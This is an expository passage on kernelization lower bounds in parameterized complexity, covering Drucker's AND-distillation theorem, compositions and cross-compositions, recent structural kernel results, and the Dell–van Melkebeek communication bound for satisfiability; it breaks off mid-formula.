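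Satisfiability with $n$ variables is FPT, since an algorithm can try all $2^n$ assignments. Deleting duplicate clauses gives a simple exponential kernel, because each variable can appear in a clause unnegated, negated or not at all, so at most $3^n$ different clauses remain. Under the standard assumption, no other preprocessing can reduce the size to a polynomial in $n$.

This is consistent with formulas with three literals per clause having only about $n^3$ different clauses. The selectors add $\log_2 t$ literals to every clause, so the combined formula has long clauses even if the original formulas had short ones. Fortnow and Santhanam draw the same conclusion for versions of Clique, Dominating Set and integer programming.

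### What became of the hash functions

Harnik and Naor's construction of collision-resistant hash functions from one-way functions uses a commitment, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A commitment to a number hides that number from every efficient observer, but its maker can later open it to prove which number it contains.

In outline, we set up a hash function for messages of $M$ bits by choosing a random position $i$ between 1 and $M$ and publishing a commitment $c$ to it. To hash a message $x$, we express the statement "$c$ is a commitment to some position where $x$ has a 1" as a formula. This formula is an OR of short formulas, one for each 1 in $x$, and it is satisfiable exactly when the $i$-th bit of $x$ is 1. The hash of $x$ is the compressed formula.

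If two different messages have the same hash, their formulas must have the same answer, so the messages agree at position $i$. Anyone who finds such a pair learns that $i$ is not a position where the messages differ. The commitment is meant to hide this kind of information, so no efficient algorithm can find collisions. The compression must be error-free, because an attacker could otherwise look for messages on which it fails. The construction needs the one-way function's code because the formula has to encode each step of computing the commitment.

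Fortnow and Santhanam concluded that this approach is unlikely to be viable in its present form. However, Harnik and Naor point out in the published version of their paper that the compression only needs to work on formulas that have a short certificate of either satisfiability or unsatisfiability. The formulas in the hash function are of this kind, since opening the commitment reveals $i$, and anyone can then look up the $i$-th bit of the message. The counting proof does not rule out such a restricted compression, because it would only show that these unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates, which they already have.

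In 2022, Bronfman and Rothblum proposed a different relaxation, in which the compression may turn an unsatisfiable formula into a yes-instance as long as no efficient algorithm can find a certificate for that instance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they built such compressions for a broad class of NP problems, but the guarantee is too weak for Harnik and Naor's hash function.

Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev (2024), in *Instance Compression, Revisited*, looked for a version of compression that is strong enough for the hash function and can still exist. They first required that no efficient attacker can find an unsatisfiable formula that the compression turns into a yes-instance. Such a compression could directly replace the original one in the construction, but they proved that, for satisfiability, it would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof follows the same counting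 argument, except that each piece of advice is a pair of a setup string and an output, because the compression depends on a public random string chosen during setup.

Their second version gives the attacker a harder task. After seeing the setup string, the attacker must find an unsatisfiable formula together with a certificate for its compressed form. Arnon and colleagues showed that, if one-way functions exist, such a compression yields collision-resistant hash functions, and that collision-resistant hash functions yield such a compression. Harnik and Naor's route is therefore still open, but building this kind of compression from one-way functions alone amounts to the original problem, which nobody had solved by the time of their paper. The compression that Arnon and colleagues build from a hash function has a short output, but the length of a certificate for it depends on the size of the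 original instance.

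## The same limit for AND, for randomized and for quantum compression

An AND-distillation of satisfiability merges a list of formulas into one short string that is a yes-instance exactly when every formula in the list is satisfiable. The string's length has the same limit as for OR. Large checking tasks often take the form of an AND, since a piece of work is correct only if all its parts are.

Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues conjectured that no such algorithm exists, and showed that, if so, treewidth and several other problems have no polynomial kernel. According to Drucker, who settled the question, the only earlier evidence was indirect and came from an unpublished result by Harry Buhrman. Buhrman constructed an oracle (an imaginary source of answers that every algorithm may consult) relative to which no NP-complete problem has an AND-distillation.

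### Why the counting proof does not settle AND

The formulas in a list are not all satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is unsatisfiable. The same algorithm that gives an AND-distillation of satisfiability therefore gives an OR-distillation of unsatisfiability if we swap yes and no in the target language.

Fortnow and Santhanam's counting proof shows that if a problem has an OR-distillation, its no-instances have short certificates that can be checked with advice. But the no-instances of unsatisfiability are the satisfiable formulas, and their satisfying assignments already serve as short certificates.

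Applying the counting argument directly to unsatisfiable formulas doesn't work either. If an AND-distillation maps a list to a no-instance, some formula in the list is unsatisfiable, but we can't necessarily tell which one from the output.

### Drucker's theorem

Drucker proved that if satisfiability has an AND-distillation into any target language, however hard, then NP ⊆ coNP/poly. More generally, an OR-distillation of any problem gives short certificates, checkable with advice, for both its yes-instances and its no-instances. This conclusion is symmetric in yes- and no-instances, so it also holds for AND-distillations.

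The theorem also allows the algorithm to make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm $A$ takes any set of $t$ formulas of $n$ bits each, and that its output has at most $t^c$ times a polynomial in $n$ bits, for some constant $c<1$. Two probabilities describe its errors:

- the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ bounds the probability that the output is a no-instance although all the formulas are satisfiable;
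- the miss rate $\beta$ bounds the probability that the output is a yes-instance although exactly one formula is unsatisfiable.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants with $\alpha+\beta<1$, then NP ⊆ coNP/poly. The sum has to be below 1 because an algorithm that ignores the formulas and outputs a yes-instance with probability $p$ has $\alpha=1-p$ and $\beta=p$. Dell points out that the theorem has no condition on $A$ when two or more formulas are unsatisfiable.

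### A guessing game

The proof turns the compression into a game for showing that a formula $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time checker plays against a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker has a stock of satisfiable formulas and secretly flips a coin. On heads, it runs $A$ on a random selection from the stock. On tails, it adds $\varphi$ to the selection before running $A$. The prover sees only the output and has to guess how the coin fell.

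Suppose first that $A$ makes no errors. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the output is a yes-instance on heads and a no-instance on tails. The prover can tell which it is, even if the target language is undecidable, so it always guesses the coin flip correctly.

If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, the output is a yes-instance in both cases, so the prover can beat chance only if the output contains some other trace of $\varphi$. A short output has little room for traces of each of $A$'s many inputs, but $A$ could still be designed to leave a clear trace of a few particular formulas. The proof therefore has to find stocks that hide every satisfiable formula.

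### How much a short output can depend on one input

The statistical distance between two random outputs $X$ and $Y$ is

$$d(X,Y)=\max_T\,\bigl|\Pr(X\in T)-\Pr(Y\in T)\bigr|,$$

where $T$ ranges over all sets of possible outputs. It is 0 if $X$ and $Y$ have the same distribution and 1 if they have no possible value in common. Someone who sees one sample, drawn from $X$ or $Y$ with equal probability, can guess its source correctly with probability at most $(1+d)/2$. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time are at distance 0.2, so a single toss allows a correct guess 60 percent of the time.

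If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, taking $T$ to be the target language shows that the game's two output distributions are at distance at least $1-\alpha-\beta$. For satisfiable formulas, we need an upper bound on the distance.

Take any $t$ satisfiable formulas and decide by independent fair coin flips which of them to give to $A$. If the output has $\varepsilon t$ bits, it can carry at most $\varepsilon t$ bits of information about the $t$ flips. Because the flips are independent, the amounts of information about the individual flips add up to no more than this total, so the average is at most $\varepsilon$ bits per flip. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts this into a bound on statistical distance. Averaged over the $t$ formulas, the distance between the outputs with and without a given formula is at most

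$$\delta=\sqrt{(2\ln 2)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Dell calls this quantity the average noise sensitivity of the map. It measures changes in the output distribution, not in individual outputs. For example, flipping any one of 100 random bits changes their parity, but fixing one bit leaves the distribution of the parity unchanged, because the other 99 still make it a fair coin flip.

The majority vote of 101 random bits shows that the square root is necessary. The output is one bit, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01. Whether one vote is fixed as yes or no affects the result only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens with probability 0.08. The distance is therefore 0.08 for each of the 101 inputs, compared with an upper bound of 0.12.

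### Finding the stocks

Since $\delta$ bounds an average, every set of $t$ satisfiable formulas has a member whose presence changes the output distribution by at most $\delta$. The other $t-1$ formulas form a stock that hides this member. We need a small number of stocks that together hide all satisfiable formulas of length $n$, of which there may be exponentially many.

Dell finds them with an argument about tournaments. In a round-robin tournament with 1,000 players and no draws, the average player wins 499.5 matches, so somebody wins at least 500. Removing that player and everyone they beat leaves at most 499 players. Repeating this removes everyone within nine rounds, so there is a group of nine players, called a dominating set, such that everybody else lost to at least one of them.

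In a hypergraph tournament, each match has $t$ players and selects one of them. The players here are the satisfiable formulas of length $n$, and each match selects the alphabetically first member that the others hide. If we draw a random match by choosing $t-1$ members first and then the last one, the last is selected with probability $1/t$ by symmetry. Some choice of the first $t-1$ must therefore hide at least a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining formulas. We keep these $t-1$ formulas as a stock, remove them and every formula they hide, and repeat. Since there are at most $2^n$ formulas, we need at most $tn$ stocks.

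These stocks depend only on $n$ and have polynomial total size, so they can serve as advice. They also make the game's distributions easy to sample. The checker flips a coin for each formula in a stock, adds $\varphi$ if required, and runs $A$. Without the advice, a polynomial-time checker might be unable to generate suitable formulas.

The advice is much larger than in the counting proof. For a million formulas of 100 bits each, the bound allows $10^8$ stocks of nearly a million formulas each, or about $10^{16}$ bits. About a million bits were enough in the earlier example for OR.

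Drucker's main proof instead finds the stocks as a strategy in a two-player game. One player chooses a stock, and the other chooses a formula that should stand out from it. If the second player draws the formula from a probability distribution, the first can fill the stock with independent samples from the same distribution, so the new formula looks like the others. The minimax theorem then gives a single randomized choice of stock that works against every formula. By a result of Richard Lipton and Neal Young, and independently Ingo Althöfer, polynomially many stocks are enough to approximate this strategy.

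### From the game to a certificate

If $\varphi$ is in one of the stocks, the checker can conclude that $\varphi$ is satisfiable. Otherwise, the checker plays the game several times with each stock. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the prover can guess well with every stock. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, at least one stock hides it, and with that stock the prover guesses correctly with probability at most $(1+\delta)/2$.

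For an error-free algorithm with $\varepsilon=0.01$, this probability is about 56 percent. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is then below one in 100,000, whereas the prover never fails if the formula is unsatisfiable.

The game depends on coin flips that the prover can't see. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert such a game into one where the checker's random bits are public. Leonard Adleman's technique then gives one polynomial-size collection of random bits that works for all formulas of length $n$, so we can add it to the advice. The prover's replies to these fixed bits form an ordinary certificate of unsatisfiability. This puts unsatisfiability in NP/poly, which contradicts the standard assumption.

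For an OR-distillation, the stocks consist of unsatisfiable formulas, and winning the game would only prove that $\varphi$ is satisfiable. To certify that $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, we must show that the two output distributions are close for some stock. Dell uses a theorem by David Xiao for this step. If two efficiently samplable distributions are guaranteed to be either at least $\Delta$ apart or at most $\delta$ apart, for constants $\delta<\Delta$, then both cases have short certificates, given suitable advice.

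### How much error the theorem rules out

The game's two cases are distinguishable if $1-\alpha-\beta$, the smallest distance for unsatisfiable formulas, exceeds $\delta$. Dell's condition for an output of $\varepsilon t$ bits is therefore

$$\alpha+\beta<1-\sqrt{(2\ln 2)\,\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the right-hand side is $1-\sqrt{0.01386}\approx 0.88$, so under the standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this compression with false-alarm and miss rates of 44 percent each. Drucker's analysis replaces $2\ln 2$ with $(\ln 2)/2$, which raises the limit to about 0.94, or 47 percent for each rate.

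Copying a random sample of the formulas easily satisfies these limits. With a million formulas of 100 bits each, an output of 10,000 bits has room for 100 of them. The sample never causes a false alarm, but if exactly one formula is unsatisfiable, the sample includes it with a probability of only one in 10,000. Dell's bound does not rule out a better compression that detects it up to 12 percent of the time.

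An AND-distillation must work for lists of any length, so we can choose $t$ large enough to make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like. Drucker rules out every distillation, for AND or OR, that succeeds with probability at least $\tfrac12+1/p(n)$ on every list, for some polynomial $p$. This settles the case of many random bits and two-sided error, which the counting proof left open.

The consequences would be even less plausible than NP ⊆ coNP/poly. Every problem in NP would have statistical zero-knowledge proofs with advice, which are interactive proofs that reveal almost nothing to the checker except that the claim is true. Drucker uses a separate argument to show that a distillation with at most 10 percent error would also give every unsatisfiable formula a two-message interactive proof that needs no advice (NP ⊆ coAM).

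For longer outputs, the bound on $\delta$ becomes useless once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.72, because a distance cannot exceed 1. Replacing Pinsker's inequality with a similar one by Igor Vajda extends the theorem to outputs of $C\,t\log t$ bits, for any constant $C$. The error probability must then be below a small inverse polynomial in $n$. For error-free algorithms, AND therefore has the same limit that the counting proof gives for OR.

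### Quantum outputs

A quantum computer could output qubits instead of ordinary bits. Describing the state of $q$ qubits can take exponentially many numbers, so qubits might seem able to store more about the formulas. Drucker considers quantum algorithms that compress a list into such a state. Some fixed measurement must recover the answer with high probability, but the measurement need not be efficient.

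The proof carries over to quantum compression with trace distance in place of statistical distance. If two equally likely quantum states are at trace distance $d$, the best possible measurement identifies the given state with probability $(1+d)/2$, just as the best test does for two distributions at statistical distance $d$. The limits on size and error are essentially the same as for ordinary bits.

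However, the quantum limits need a different assumption, that unsatisfiability has no two-message quantum interactive proofs with advice. Quantum compression would give such a proof through the game, and Drucker knew of no way to turn it into an ordinary certificate by fixing the random bits, as Adleman's technique does for classical proofs. Three-message quantum proofs exist for every problem solvable with polynomial memory, including unsatisfiability, but at the time of his paper nobody knew whether two messages were enough.

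### Majority, parity and other combinations

Dell extends the theorem to every non-constant rule that depends only on how many formulas are satisfiable. For example, suppose an algorithm compresses the question of whether most of 101 formulas are satisfiable. If we fix 50 of them to be formulas we know are satisfiable, the answer is yes exactly when at least one of the other 51 is satisfiable, so the algorithm gives an OR-compression of those 51. The 50 fixed formulas become part of the advice.

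Parity asks whether an odd number of formulas are satisfiable. It gives the same answer as OR when at most one formula is satisfiable, which is all the theorem requires.

Drucker also considers rules that treat the formulas differently. Suppose making one formula satisfiable can change the overall answer from yes to no. If we fix the other formulas so that this happens, the algorithm translates unsatisfiable formulas into yes-instances of the target problem. If that problem is in NP, its certificates prove unsatisfiability, however long the output is.

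For the remaining rules, making more formulas satisfiable can never change the overall answer from yes to no. Drucker looks for many separate groups of formulas such that changing all the answers in any one group changes the overall answer. Each group can act as a single input to an OR or an AND, so the theorem applies if there are enough groups.

Some rules have very few such groups. In one example, ten formulas spell out an address in binary, with satisfiable standing for 1, and the overall answer is whether the formula at that address, out of 1,024 others, is satisfiable. At most 11 of the 1,034 formulas matter at a time. For rules of this kind, Drucker gives another proof, which assumes only that NP is not contained in coAM and works for any target language. His methods don't cover some rules of this type whose list of valid addresses is too complicated to compute efficiently.

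### What only the counting proof covers

The counting proof applies to some algorithms that Drucker's method cannot handle. A co-nondeterministic merging algorithm may make guesses. If at least one formula is satisfiable, every guess must lead to a yes-instance, and if none is, at least one guess must lead to a no-instance. The certificate in the counting proof can include such a guess, even if it is the only one among exponentially many.

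Such an algorithm would be of little use in the guessing game. If we replace its guesses with random bits, the correct no-instance may appear with exponentially small probability, so one error rate is almost 1. The output distribution is then nearly the same whether or not $\varphi$ is satisfiable. Dell also notes that the counting argument seems to require the merging to work for any number of satisfiable formulas, not just zero or one. Stefan Kratsch and others have used co-nondeterministic merging to prove lower bounds on kernels.

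The other exception is protocols in which a polynomial-time algorithm sends several messages to an all-powerful solver and may use the replies to decide what to send next. Dell and van Melkebeek extended the limit for OR to such protocols, counting only the bits sent to the solver. Drucker leaves open whether his results can be extended in the same way, and reports that the obvious adaptation seems to fail. His checker has to generate the compressed outputs on its own, but in these protocols the later messages depend on replies that only the solver can compute.

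## Carrying the limit over to particular problems by composition

Under the standard assumption, no fast algorithm can distill a long list of formulas into one short instance equivalent to their OR or AND. To derive a limit on kernels from this for a problem such as $k$-Path, we need a way to combine many instances of the problem into one without increasing the parameter much. A polynomial kernel would then shrink the combined instance to a short string, which would give such a distillation.

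Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues called such a packing a composition. An OR-composition for a parameterized problem is a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any number of instances with the same parameter $k$ and outputs one instance of the same problem such that

- the output is a yes-instance if and only if at least one of the inputs is;
- the output's parameter is at most a fixed polynomial in $k$, however many inputs there are.

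An AND-composition outputs a yes-instance if and only if all the inputs are yes-instances. In both cases the output may be as long as all the inputs together, so some compositions are very easy to find.

### Graphs side by side

The disjoint union of $t$ graphs is the single graph formed by placing them side by side with no edges between them. A path in the union can't cross from one of the original graphs to another, so the union contains a path on $k$ vertices exactly when at least one of the original graphs does. Since the parameter is still $k$, taking the disjoint union is an OR-composition for $k$-Path.

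If $k$-Path had a polynomial kernel, we could distill any list of formulas of at most $n$ bits each as follows.

1. Translate each formula into an instance of $k$-Path, which is NP-complete. The graphs have at most $N$ vertices, for some $N$ polynomial in $n$. Discard any instance with $k>N$, because its answer is no.
2. Sort the remaining instances by $k$, which gives at most $N$ groups.
3. Form the disjoint union of the graphs in each group and compute its kernel. The kernel's size is polynomial in $k$, and therefore in $n$.
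4. Output the list of kernels.

At least one formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one kernel on the list is a yes-instance. The list has at most $N$ entries, each of polynomial size, no matter how many formulas there were. Producing such a list would be an OR-distillation, which Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem rules out. For a million graphs of 100 vertices each and $k=50$, a kernel of $k^3$ bits would have 125,000 bits, or one bit for every eight graphs.

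The same construction gives an AND-composition for treewidth. If every graph has a tree of bags with at most $k+1$ vertices each, we can connect these trees into one for the union, because the graphs share no vertices. Conversely, we can get a tree for any one of the graphs from a tree for the union by deleting all other vertices from the bags. The union therefore has treewidth at most $k$ exactly when all the graphs do. Deciding whether a graph has treewidth at most $k$ is NP-hard, so a polynomial kernel would give an AND-distillation, which Drucker's theorem rules out.

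Disjoint unions also work for Clique when the parameter is the graph's treewidth. Any clique in the union lies within one of the original graphs, and the treewidth of the union is the largest of their treewidths.

Disjoint unions fail as compositions when the parameters of the instances add up. If each of $t$ graphs needs $k$ vertices to cover its edges, their union needs $tk$. This failure is consistent with Vertex Cover having a polynomial kernel. But the same problem arises for Clique parameterized by the vertex cover number (the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover), which has no polynomial kernel. Proving this requires a construction in which all the graphs share one small vertex cover.

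### Cross-composition

Bodlaender, Jansen and Kratsch (2010), in *Cross-Composition*, gave a more flexible definition. An NP-hard problem $L$ cross-composes into a parameterized problem $Q$ if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn any list of similar instances $x_1,\ldots,x_t$ of $L$ into one instance of $Q$ that is a yes-instance exactly when at least one $x_i$ is, and whose parameter is at most polynomial in

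$$\max_i |x_i|+\log t.$$

The source problem $L$ can differ from $Q$ and needs no parameter, so we can choose whichever NP-hard problem is easiest to pack. The parameter of the output may also grow with the size of the largest input instance.

We can choose which instances count as similar, as long as a polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether two instances are similar and the strings of length at most $s$ fall into a number of groups polynomial in $s$. For Clique, two instances are similar if their graphs have the same number of vertices and they ask for the same clique size. This gives $O(n^2)$ groups for graphs with up to $n$ vertices, plus one group for strings that don't describe a valid instance.

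The term $\log t$ is harmless because a long enough list of short strings must contain duplicates, and deleting them doesn't change the OR. There are fewer than $2^{s+1}$ bit strings of length at most $s$, so after the deletion $\log_2 t<s+1$. A parameter that is polynomial in $s+\log t$ is therefore polynomial in $s$ alone. The rest of the proof is the same as for $k$-Path. We translate the formulas into instances of $L$, sort them into groups, pack each group, compute the kernels and output the list. An AND version of the definition works in the same way.

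If the parameter grows like a small power of $t$ instead, the argument no longer excludes every polynomial, but it still limits the exponent.

For Clique parameterized by vertex cover number, Bodlaender and colleagues combine $t$ graphs on the same $n$ vertices, each to be tested for a clique of size $\ell$, into one new graph. The new graph has one vertex for each input graph. No two of these vertices are adjacent, so a clique can contain at most one of them, and that vertex selects an input graph. All other vertices belong to a shared cover, and $\ell n$ of them are used to choose $\ell$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$, which stand for vertices of the selected graph.

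For each pair of numbers $p$ and $q$, the cover also contains three checking vertices. The first is compatible with every choice, the second only with choices that leave out $p$, and the third only with choices that leave out $q$. The vertex for an input graph is adjacent to the first checking vertex if that graph has the edge $pq$, and to the other two if it doesn't. The new target size forces the clique to contain a checking vertex for every pair, so the choices can include both $p$ and $q$ only if the selected graph has that edge.

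The cover has $\ell n+3\binom n2$ vertices. For $n=100$ and $\ell=10$ that is 15,850, whether we pack a thousand graphs or a billion.

### Giving each instance an address

Most constructions can't use a separate vertex to select each instance, so they number the instances in binary and use about $\log_2 t$ small gadgets to select a number, as the selector variables did for formulas in clause form.

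In Set Cover, for example, we must decide whether $\ell$ sets from a given collection together contain every element of a universe of $u$ elements. With $u$ as the parameter, the problem is FPT, because at most $2^u$ sets remain after we delete duplicates. Bodlaender and colleagues credit Michael Dom, Daniel Lokshtanov and Saket Saurabh with the proof that it has no polynomial kernel. The cross-composition below, from unparameterized Set Cover, also proves this.

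Suppose $t$ companies have each listed their employees' skills, using the same list of $u$ skills. We want to know whether at least one company can form a team of at most $\ell$ employees who together have all the skills. We can assume $\ell<u$, since a team of $u$ employees could include one for each skill. When we put all the employees into one pool, we add requirements to the list of skills so that a team can't mix people from different companies.

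We number the companies in binary with $b=\lceil\log_2 t\rceil$ digits. The team has $\ell$ seats in a row, and we replace each employee with $\ell$ copies, one for each seat. For each seat we add a requirement that only the copies for that seat meet. Since the team has at most $\ell$ members, it must have exactly one in each seat.

For every two neighbouring seats and every digit position, we add two requirements, labelled 0 and 1. The person in the left seat meets the requirement that matches their company's digit in that position, and the person in the right seat meets the one that does not match their company's digit. Together they meet both requirements exactly when the two digits agree. A team that meets every requirement therefore comes from a single company. Conversely, any team from one company meets all the added requirements, and if it has fewer than $\ell$ members, copies of its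 members can fill the empty seats.

The universe now has

$$u+\ell+2(\ell-1)b$$

elements. With a million companies, 50 skills and ten seats, this is $50+10+360=420$.

### Moving a lower bound from one problem to another

Once we have a lower bound for one problem, we can often use a polynomial parameter transformation to derive lower bounds for other problems without a new composition. This is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of a source parameterized problem into an equivalent instance of a target parameterized problem, whose parameter is at most polynomial in the original one. If the target has a polynomial compression, then so does the source, because we can apply the transformation and then compress the result. Therefore, if we know that the source has no polynomial compression, we can conclude that the target has none either.

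An ordinary translation between NP-complete problems doesn't guarantee this, because it may make the parameter as large as the whole instance. For example, we can translate Set Cover into Vertex Cover, which has a polynomial kernel, but under the standard assumption every such translation must make the cover size $k$ grow faster than any polynomial in $u$.

We can transform Set Cover with parameter $u$ into Dominating Set with the vertex cover number as parameter. Dominating Set asks for a small set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. We build a graph with one vertex for each element and one for each set, and join each set to the elements it contains. We then add a vertex $r$ adjacent to all the sets and a vertex $r'$ adjacent only to $r$, and ask for a dominating set of size $\ell+1$.

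If $\ell$ sets cover the universe, these sets and $r$ form a dominating set, since $r$ dominates all the other sets and $r'$. Conversely, suppose there is a dominating set of size $\ell+1$. It must contain $r$ or $r'$, and we can replace $r'$ with $r$, which dominates everything that $r'$ does. Since $r$ also dominates all set vertices, we can replace any element in the solution with a set that contains it. (If there is no such set, the answer to the Set Cover instance is no.) The solution then consists of $r$ and at most $\ell$ sets, which cover the universe.

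Every edge of this graph has an element or $r$ as an endpoint. The graph therefore has a vertex cover of size $u+1$ regardless of the number of sets, and Dominating Set has no polynomial kernel for this parameter.

Some transformations are even shorter. Bodlaender and colleagues turn their result on Clique into one on Vertex Cover by taking the complement of the graph, which joins exactly those pairs of vertices that had no edge before. Cliques become independent sets, and the vertices outside a vertex cover, which had no edges among themselves, become a clique. Vertex Cover therefore has no polynomial kernel when the parameter is the number of vertices one must delete to leave a clique.

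### Where recent results draw the line

Much current research studies which parameters give a particular problem a polynomial kernel. A common parameter is the distance to a simple class of graphs, which is the smallest number of vertices whose deletion leaves a graph in that class. The vertex cover number is the distance to graphs without edges. The distance to forests is never larger, because every graph without edges is a forest.

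A polynomial kernel for one parameter also gives one for every larger parameter, so a lower bound for one parameter also holds for every smaller one. Researchers therefore try to find how small a parameter can get before a problem no longer has a polynomial kernel.

For Vertex Cover, Jansen and Bodlaender found a polynomial kernel when the parameter is the distance to forests, which have treewidth 1. Marek Cygan and colleagues showed that no polynomial kernel exists when the parameter is the distance to graphs of treewidth 2. Greilhuber and Sharma (2026), in *A Dividing Line for Structural Kernelization of Component Order Connectivity*, find the corresponding boundary for a more general problem, in which deleting $k$ vertices must leave connected pieces of at most $d$ vertices each. With $d=1$ this is Vertex Cover.

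For any fixed $d\ge 2$, the problem has no polynomial kernel when the parameter is the distance to forests of pathwidth 2. For the distance to graphs of pathwidth 1, Greilhuber and Sharma give a kernel with $O(|M|^4)$ vertices, where $M$ is a given set whose deletion leaves such a graph. Each connected component of the remaining graph is a caterpillar, which is a path with single vertices attached to it. If $d$ is part of the input, the problem has no polynomial kernel even when the parameter is the vertex cover number plus $k$, although it is still FPT.

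Many of these lines depend on minimal blocking sets. For Vertex Cover, a blocking set is a set of vertices that is not contained in any smallest cover, and it is minimal if every proper subset is contained in one. In the path $a,b,c,d$, the vertices $a$ and $d$ form a minimal blocking set. The smallest covers have two vertices, and $\{a,d\}$ is not a cover because it misses the edge between $b$ and $c$. However, $a$ is in the smallest cover $\{a,c\}$, and $d$ is in the smallest cover $\{b,d\}$.

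A piece of a graph with such a set can represent a clause in a formula. For each variable, we build two adjacent vertices, one for the variable and one for its negation. A cover that uses only one of them sets the variable to true or false. We join each vertex of the blocking set to one literal of the clause. If that literal is false, its vertex is not in the cover, so the cover must contain the corresponding vertex of the blocking set. The piece has a minimum cover containing all the vertices forced in this way unless every literal in the clause is false. Only the two vertices for each variable count towards the distance, so the parameter stays small however many clauses there are.

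A class of graphs is minor-closed if deleting vertices or edges, or merging neighbours, always gives another graph in the class. Marin Bougeret and colleagues proved in 2022 that Vertex Cover, parameterized by the distance to such a class, has a polynomial kernel exactly when some constant limits the size of all minimal blocking sets in the class.

*Exploring Minimal Blocking Sets for Kernelization Lower Bounds for F-Minor Deletion* (Ghazy, Greilhuber and Hartmann, 2026) extends the negative half to a large family of problems, in which deleting $k$ vertices must leave a graph without certain forbidden minors (graphs reachable by these same steps). If all the forbidden minors are connected and the class allows any number of copies of a piece with a minimal blocking set of $b$ vertices, no kernel has size substantially below $|M|^b$. If $b$ can be arbitrarily large, there is no polynomial kernel.

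They also show that, for fixed $\eta\ge1$, the problem of deleting $k$ vertices to reduce the pathwidth to at most $\eta$ has no polynomial kernel when parameterized by the distance to graphs of pathwidth $\eta+1$. Polynomial kernels do exist for the distance to pathwidth $\eta$, which is the size of the smallest solution. But blocking sets don't explain every case. For Feedback Vertex Set, Ghazy and colleagues describe a minor-closed class whose minimal blocking sets have at most two vertices, yet there is no polynomial kernel for the distance to it.

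Whether a problem has a polynomial kernel can also depend on structure specific to the application. *Limits of Kernelization and Parametrization for Phylogenetic Diversity with Dependencies* (Holtgrefe, Schestag and Zeh, 2026) studies which $k$ species to protect in order to preserve as much evolutionary history as possible. In the strictest version, protecting a predator is pointless unless all its prey are protected too. This problem is FPT when parameterized by the vertex cover number of the food web, but it has no polynomial kernel for this parameter, even if we add the required amount of diversity to it. The proof packs many Clique instances into one food web and uses groups of species as the binary digits of an instance's index. Each of these species needs so many prey of its own that a solution can include only enough of them to encode one index.

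When the parameter is the distance to a clique, the same problem has a kernel with at most $2|Z|$ species, where $Z$ is a set of species whose removal leaves a food web in which every two species are linked. A food web has no cycles, so the species outside $Z$ form a ranking in which each one eats all those below it. Protecting the species in place $j$ requires protecting the $j-1$ species below it. We can assume that a solution has exactly $k$ species, so it includes none above place $k$. At most $|Z|$ of its species come from $Z$, so it must include the lowest $k-|Z|$ species in the ranking. This leaves only the next $|Z|$ species in the ranking and those in $Z$ undecided.

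For Odd Domination, it is not yet fully known which parameters allow a polynomial kernel. The problem resembles the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a vertex switches its own light and those of its neighbours. All lights start on, and the question is whether at most $k$ presses can turn them all off. *Parameterized Complexity of Odd Domination and its Generalization* (Kokai, Saito et al., 2026) proves that there is no polynomial kernel for the distance to forests, the distance to disjoint unions of cliques, or treedepth, although the problem is FPT for each of these parameters. Whether it has a polynomial kernel for the vertex cover number is open. The paper also shows that no such kernel exists for the vertex cover number if some lights may start off and some buttons may leave their own light unchanged.

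### What a lower bound leaves open

A problem without a polynomial kernel can still be easy to solve when the parameter is small. If $Z$ is a vertex cover of a graph, no edge joins two vertices outside $Z$, so any clique contains at most one vertex outside $Z$. An algorithm can therefore find the largest clique in $O(2^{|Z|}n^2)$ time by trying all subsets of $Z$, of which there are about a million when $|Z|=20$.

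The lower bounds also concern the worst case. Their proofs use instances that combine a huge number of unrelated graphs around a small shared part, and few graphs in practice look like this. Like the distillation theorems, the bounds are asymptotic, so they rule out nothing for any single value of the parameter.

A problem with no polynomial kernel for one parameter can have one for another. Vertex Cover has no polynomial kernel when the parameter is the distance to a clique, but when the parameter is the allowed cover size $k$, the Nemhauser–Trotter rule reduces every graph to at most $2k$ vertices. Similarly, Feedback Vertex Set has no polynomial kernel for the distance to a clique, but it has a kernel with at most $4k^2$ vertices when $k$ is the solution size.

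Restricting a problem can also make a polynomial kernel possible. Bodlaender and colleagues show that the problem of colouring a graph with as few colours as possible, so that neighbours get different colours, has no polynomial kernel when parameterized by the vertex cover number. If the number of colours is fixed at $q$, the problem has a polynomial kernel, but the exponent in its size bound has to grow with $q$.

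## Exact size bounds and communication with an all-powerful solver

Even a polynomial kernel can be large. Buss's rules may leave $k^2$ edges for Vertex Cover, and the sunflower rule may leave about $k^3$ triples for 3-Hitting Set. To find out whether better preprocessing could lower these exponents, Holger Dell and Dieter van Melkebeek studied a more general task, in which a fast algorithm may consult a solver with unlimited computing power but must send it as few bits as possible.

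### A game in which only the questions cost anything

Dell and van Melkebeek (2010), in *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses*, define a communication protocol between two players. Richard Lipton's blog post *Ask Bob* (2011) presents it as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has the whole instance but must run in polynomial time. Bob can compute anything, but he knows only what Alice sends him about the instance. They can exchange many messages, and Bob always answers truthfully. At the end, Alice must know whether the answer is yes or no. The protocol is measured by the number of bits she sends. Bob's replies don't count, although Alice only has time to read polynomially many bits.

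Suppose the instance is a formula with $n$ variables and clauses of $d$ literals each. Alice can always send Bob the entire formula by sending one bit for each of the $2^d\binom nd$ possible clauses to indicate whether it occurs. With $n=100$ and $d=3$, this takes $8\cdot 161{,}700=1{,}293{,}600$ bits. In general, the message is $O(n^d)$ bits long.

Dell and van Melkebeek proved that Alice can hardly do better. For every $d\ge 3$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, no protocol has cost

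$$O(n^{d-\varepsilon})$$

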